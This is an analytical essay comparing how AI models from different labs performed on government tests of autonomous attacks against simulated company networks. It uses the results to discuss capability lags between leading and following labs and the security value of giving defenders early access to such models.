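In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which was released a month before Kimi K3. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable publicly available American models finished it in six and seven.

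According to UK AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat this network in April. A Chinese model therefore beat it once within about three months, but much less reliably. Other comparisons give somewhat longer lags. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of an American model released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber index.

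Reliability matters less if an attacker can try again. At a 10 percent chance per attempt, 22 independent attempts would give Kimi K3 a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time needs two attempts to reach that chance. More attempts can therefore make up for a less reliable model, but repeated attempts would be harder in practice than in the test. The test network had no active defenders, alarms had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. A real defender might be alerted to the other attempts by the first failure.

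On a harder network, more attempts with an older model might not have helped. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two leading American models in July, had never succeeded. The network was well protected and had no deliberate way in. But it too had no active defenders, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.

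These results fit a capability with a threshold. On the hard network, a lag of less than five months separated failing every time from succeeding every time, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expects of a short lead. On the easier network, a follower passed the threshold within months, and the leader was then only more reliable. If its models kept improving and its targets' defenses did not, a leader in hacking would therefore have a series of short periods when it could enter systems that its rival could not.

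Anthropic used one such period for defence. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before any general release so that they could repair their software. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed more security flaws in Firefox in one month with the model's help than in the whole of 2025.

A defender's early access to an AI model can have a lasting effect, because a repaired flaw stays repaired when the attacker gets an equally good model. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new AI model finds 80 of them at random. If the attacker and the defender get the AI model at the same time, the attacker may use many of its 80 before the defender has repaired any. If the defender has repaired its 80 first, the attacker can expect to find only 16 of the 20 that remain.

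The repairs also reach the leader's rivals, who use many of the same programs. When an American company fixes a flaw in a web browser, American intelligence agencies can no longer use that flaw against a Chinese computer with the update installed. Project Glasswing therefore gave up some of the relative advantage that a secret lead in hacking would have brought, but it produced an absolute gain in security that remains after other laboratories catch up.
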